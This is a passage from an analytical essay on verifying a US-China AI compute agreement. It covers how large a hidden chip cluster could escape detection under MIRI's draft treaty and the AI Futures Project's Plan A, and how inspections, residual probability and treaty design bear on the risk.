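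A treaty drafted by researchers at MIRI sets the strictest limit. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule leaves a wide margin of safety. But searching buildings could not enforce it, so compliance would have to depend on tracking the chips or on people reporting violations.

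Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, but they attach no probability to that conclusion. They say the true limit depends on what intelligence agencies can do by combining all their methods, which is hard to judge from public information. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home.

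### Plan A's estimate of diverted compute

The AI Futures Project addresses a related question in its work on Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. The figure describes the hidden stock on the day the deal starts. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year earlier and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

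In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. For that total, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later discovers the project.

Other accounts of the plan give similar percentages, but they don't all measure the same thing. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten describes the United States as confident that it can audit at least 98.5% of China's chips. A percentage of China's chips is a much smaller amount than the same percentage of the world's, because Chinese owners have about 5.5% of the world's AI chips, not counting smuggled ones, by the figures Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI.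 At that proportion, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about a quarter of China's.

Plan A's range is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.05% of the scenario's world total, half the smallest amount in the range, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim that such a site would be found. It is more concerned with whether a cheater could hide enough compute to overtake everybody else, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether anyone could hide enough to break a given limit.

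A large stock is also harder to hide than a single site. If 1.5 million H100-equivalents were spread over 15 sites of 100,000, and each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 79%. With 150 sites of 10,000 and a 2% chance for each, it would be 95%. In either case most of the stock might stay hidden, but the verifier would know that the country was cheating.

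### The amount of compute and the probability that it exists

None of these estimates is a probability that China, or anyone else, would cheat. The 0.1% to 1.4% range applies only if China tries to cheat. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for put a rough limit on how large a hidden cluster could be. That limit would be the same whether the chance of a hidden cluster was 1% or 50%.

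Clean inspections can reduce the expected amount of hidden compute much faster than they reduce the probability that some exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden facility exists, and that it would be equally likely to have 100,000 H100-equivalents or 10,000. Each round of inspections has a 90% chance of finding a large facility and a 10% chance of finding a small one. Before any inspections, the expected amount of hidden compute is 5,500 H100-equivalents. Three clean rounds lower the probability of a hidden facility to 3.9%, a fall of about 61%, and the expected amount to about 390 H100-equivalents, a fall of 93%. The expected amount falls further because any facility that is still hidden is almost certainly small.

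Reporting only the 3.9% would understate how much the inspections had reduced the risk if danger grows in proportion to a facility's size, but it would be the right figure to worry about if the small facility could do as much harm as the large one.

### Why Plan A's authors expect to be confident by 2040

The plan expresses high confidence that there is no covert project by 2040 in its scenario. It attributes this to better technology, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to check what AI systems are doing without exposing private information. With less confidence, it also concludes that somebody would very likely have detected a covert project as large as the one it models even without this technology.

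They expect new methods to shrink s, the undetectable share. With a 10% prior and s at 20%, getting the floor below 0.1% requires lowering s to 0.9%, so lie detectors would have to expose more than 95% of the facilities that the old methods could never find. Nobody knows whether they could do this, particularly if the government being tested controls which of its officials and engineers take the test.

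*AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a scenario in which the plan works, and the confidence reached by 2040 is part of that story. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet. His point about initial declarations is the most serious one for hidden facilities.

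### Whether a 2% remainder is tolerable

Suppose a government gains B from an agreement if nobody has a hidden facility, and loses H if somebody does. With a remaining probability r, the agreement is worth keeping on average if

(1 − r) × B > r × H.

With the 2.2% floor, this holds as long as H is less than 45 times B. With a floor of 0.11%, it holds up to about 900 times B, and with a floor of 16.7%, only up to five times B. A 2.2% floor could therefore be acceptable for a facility that would need 79 years to break the limit, but unacceptable for one that could give its owner a decisive military advantage within a year.

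A government also has to compare B and H with what would happen without the agreement. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their draft treaty has downsides, but think it is worth pursuing because a race to build superintelligence would be more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a small chance of one secret project under a treaty may be better than several large projects that everyone knows about. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty before signing, but it is less persuasive if the treaty makes a secret project more dangerous by holding back everyone who obeys it.

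The strategic value of a covert project depends on the treaty's design. A researcher involved in Plan A argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic value under the plan, because legal projects would have so much more compute. If governments instead dismantled the chip industry, new chips would be much harder to get, but each hidden chip would be more valuable. With only a million H100-equivalents left in legal use, the same covert project would have a tenth as much compute as everyone else combined, which might matter a great deal.

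The harm also depends on how fast ideas spread. Plan A would make AI research public, even though new algorithms would then reach any covert project. It therefore aims for most progress to come from adding compute, which a covert project can't copy. The estimate that a cheater would need more than a decade depends partly on this aim succeeding. One response to *AI 2040* is that rules on giant clusters alone might not be enough if researchers can keep sharing ideas freely. A sufficiently efficient algorithm could make a small hidden site dangerous, and a remaining 2% probability that seemed tolerable when the agreement began would then need to be reassessed.

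In early 1963, governments argued over whether a test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. In the running example, going from three to seven would cut the remaining probability from 1.4% to 0.09% if the rounds were independent, but only from 2.6% to 2.2% with a 20% blind spot. Negotiators facing such a blind spot would gain little from four more inspections of the same kind, and would do better to ask for access to closed military bases or for a different method.

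The two governments eventually left underground tests out of their treaty. The drafters of an AI agreement could similarly set the compute limit high enough that inspectors can find most of the facilities able to break it. That would lower s immediately, but it would also make every smaller facility legal, and the limit would have to come down if smaller facilities became dangerous.
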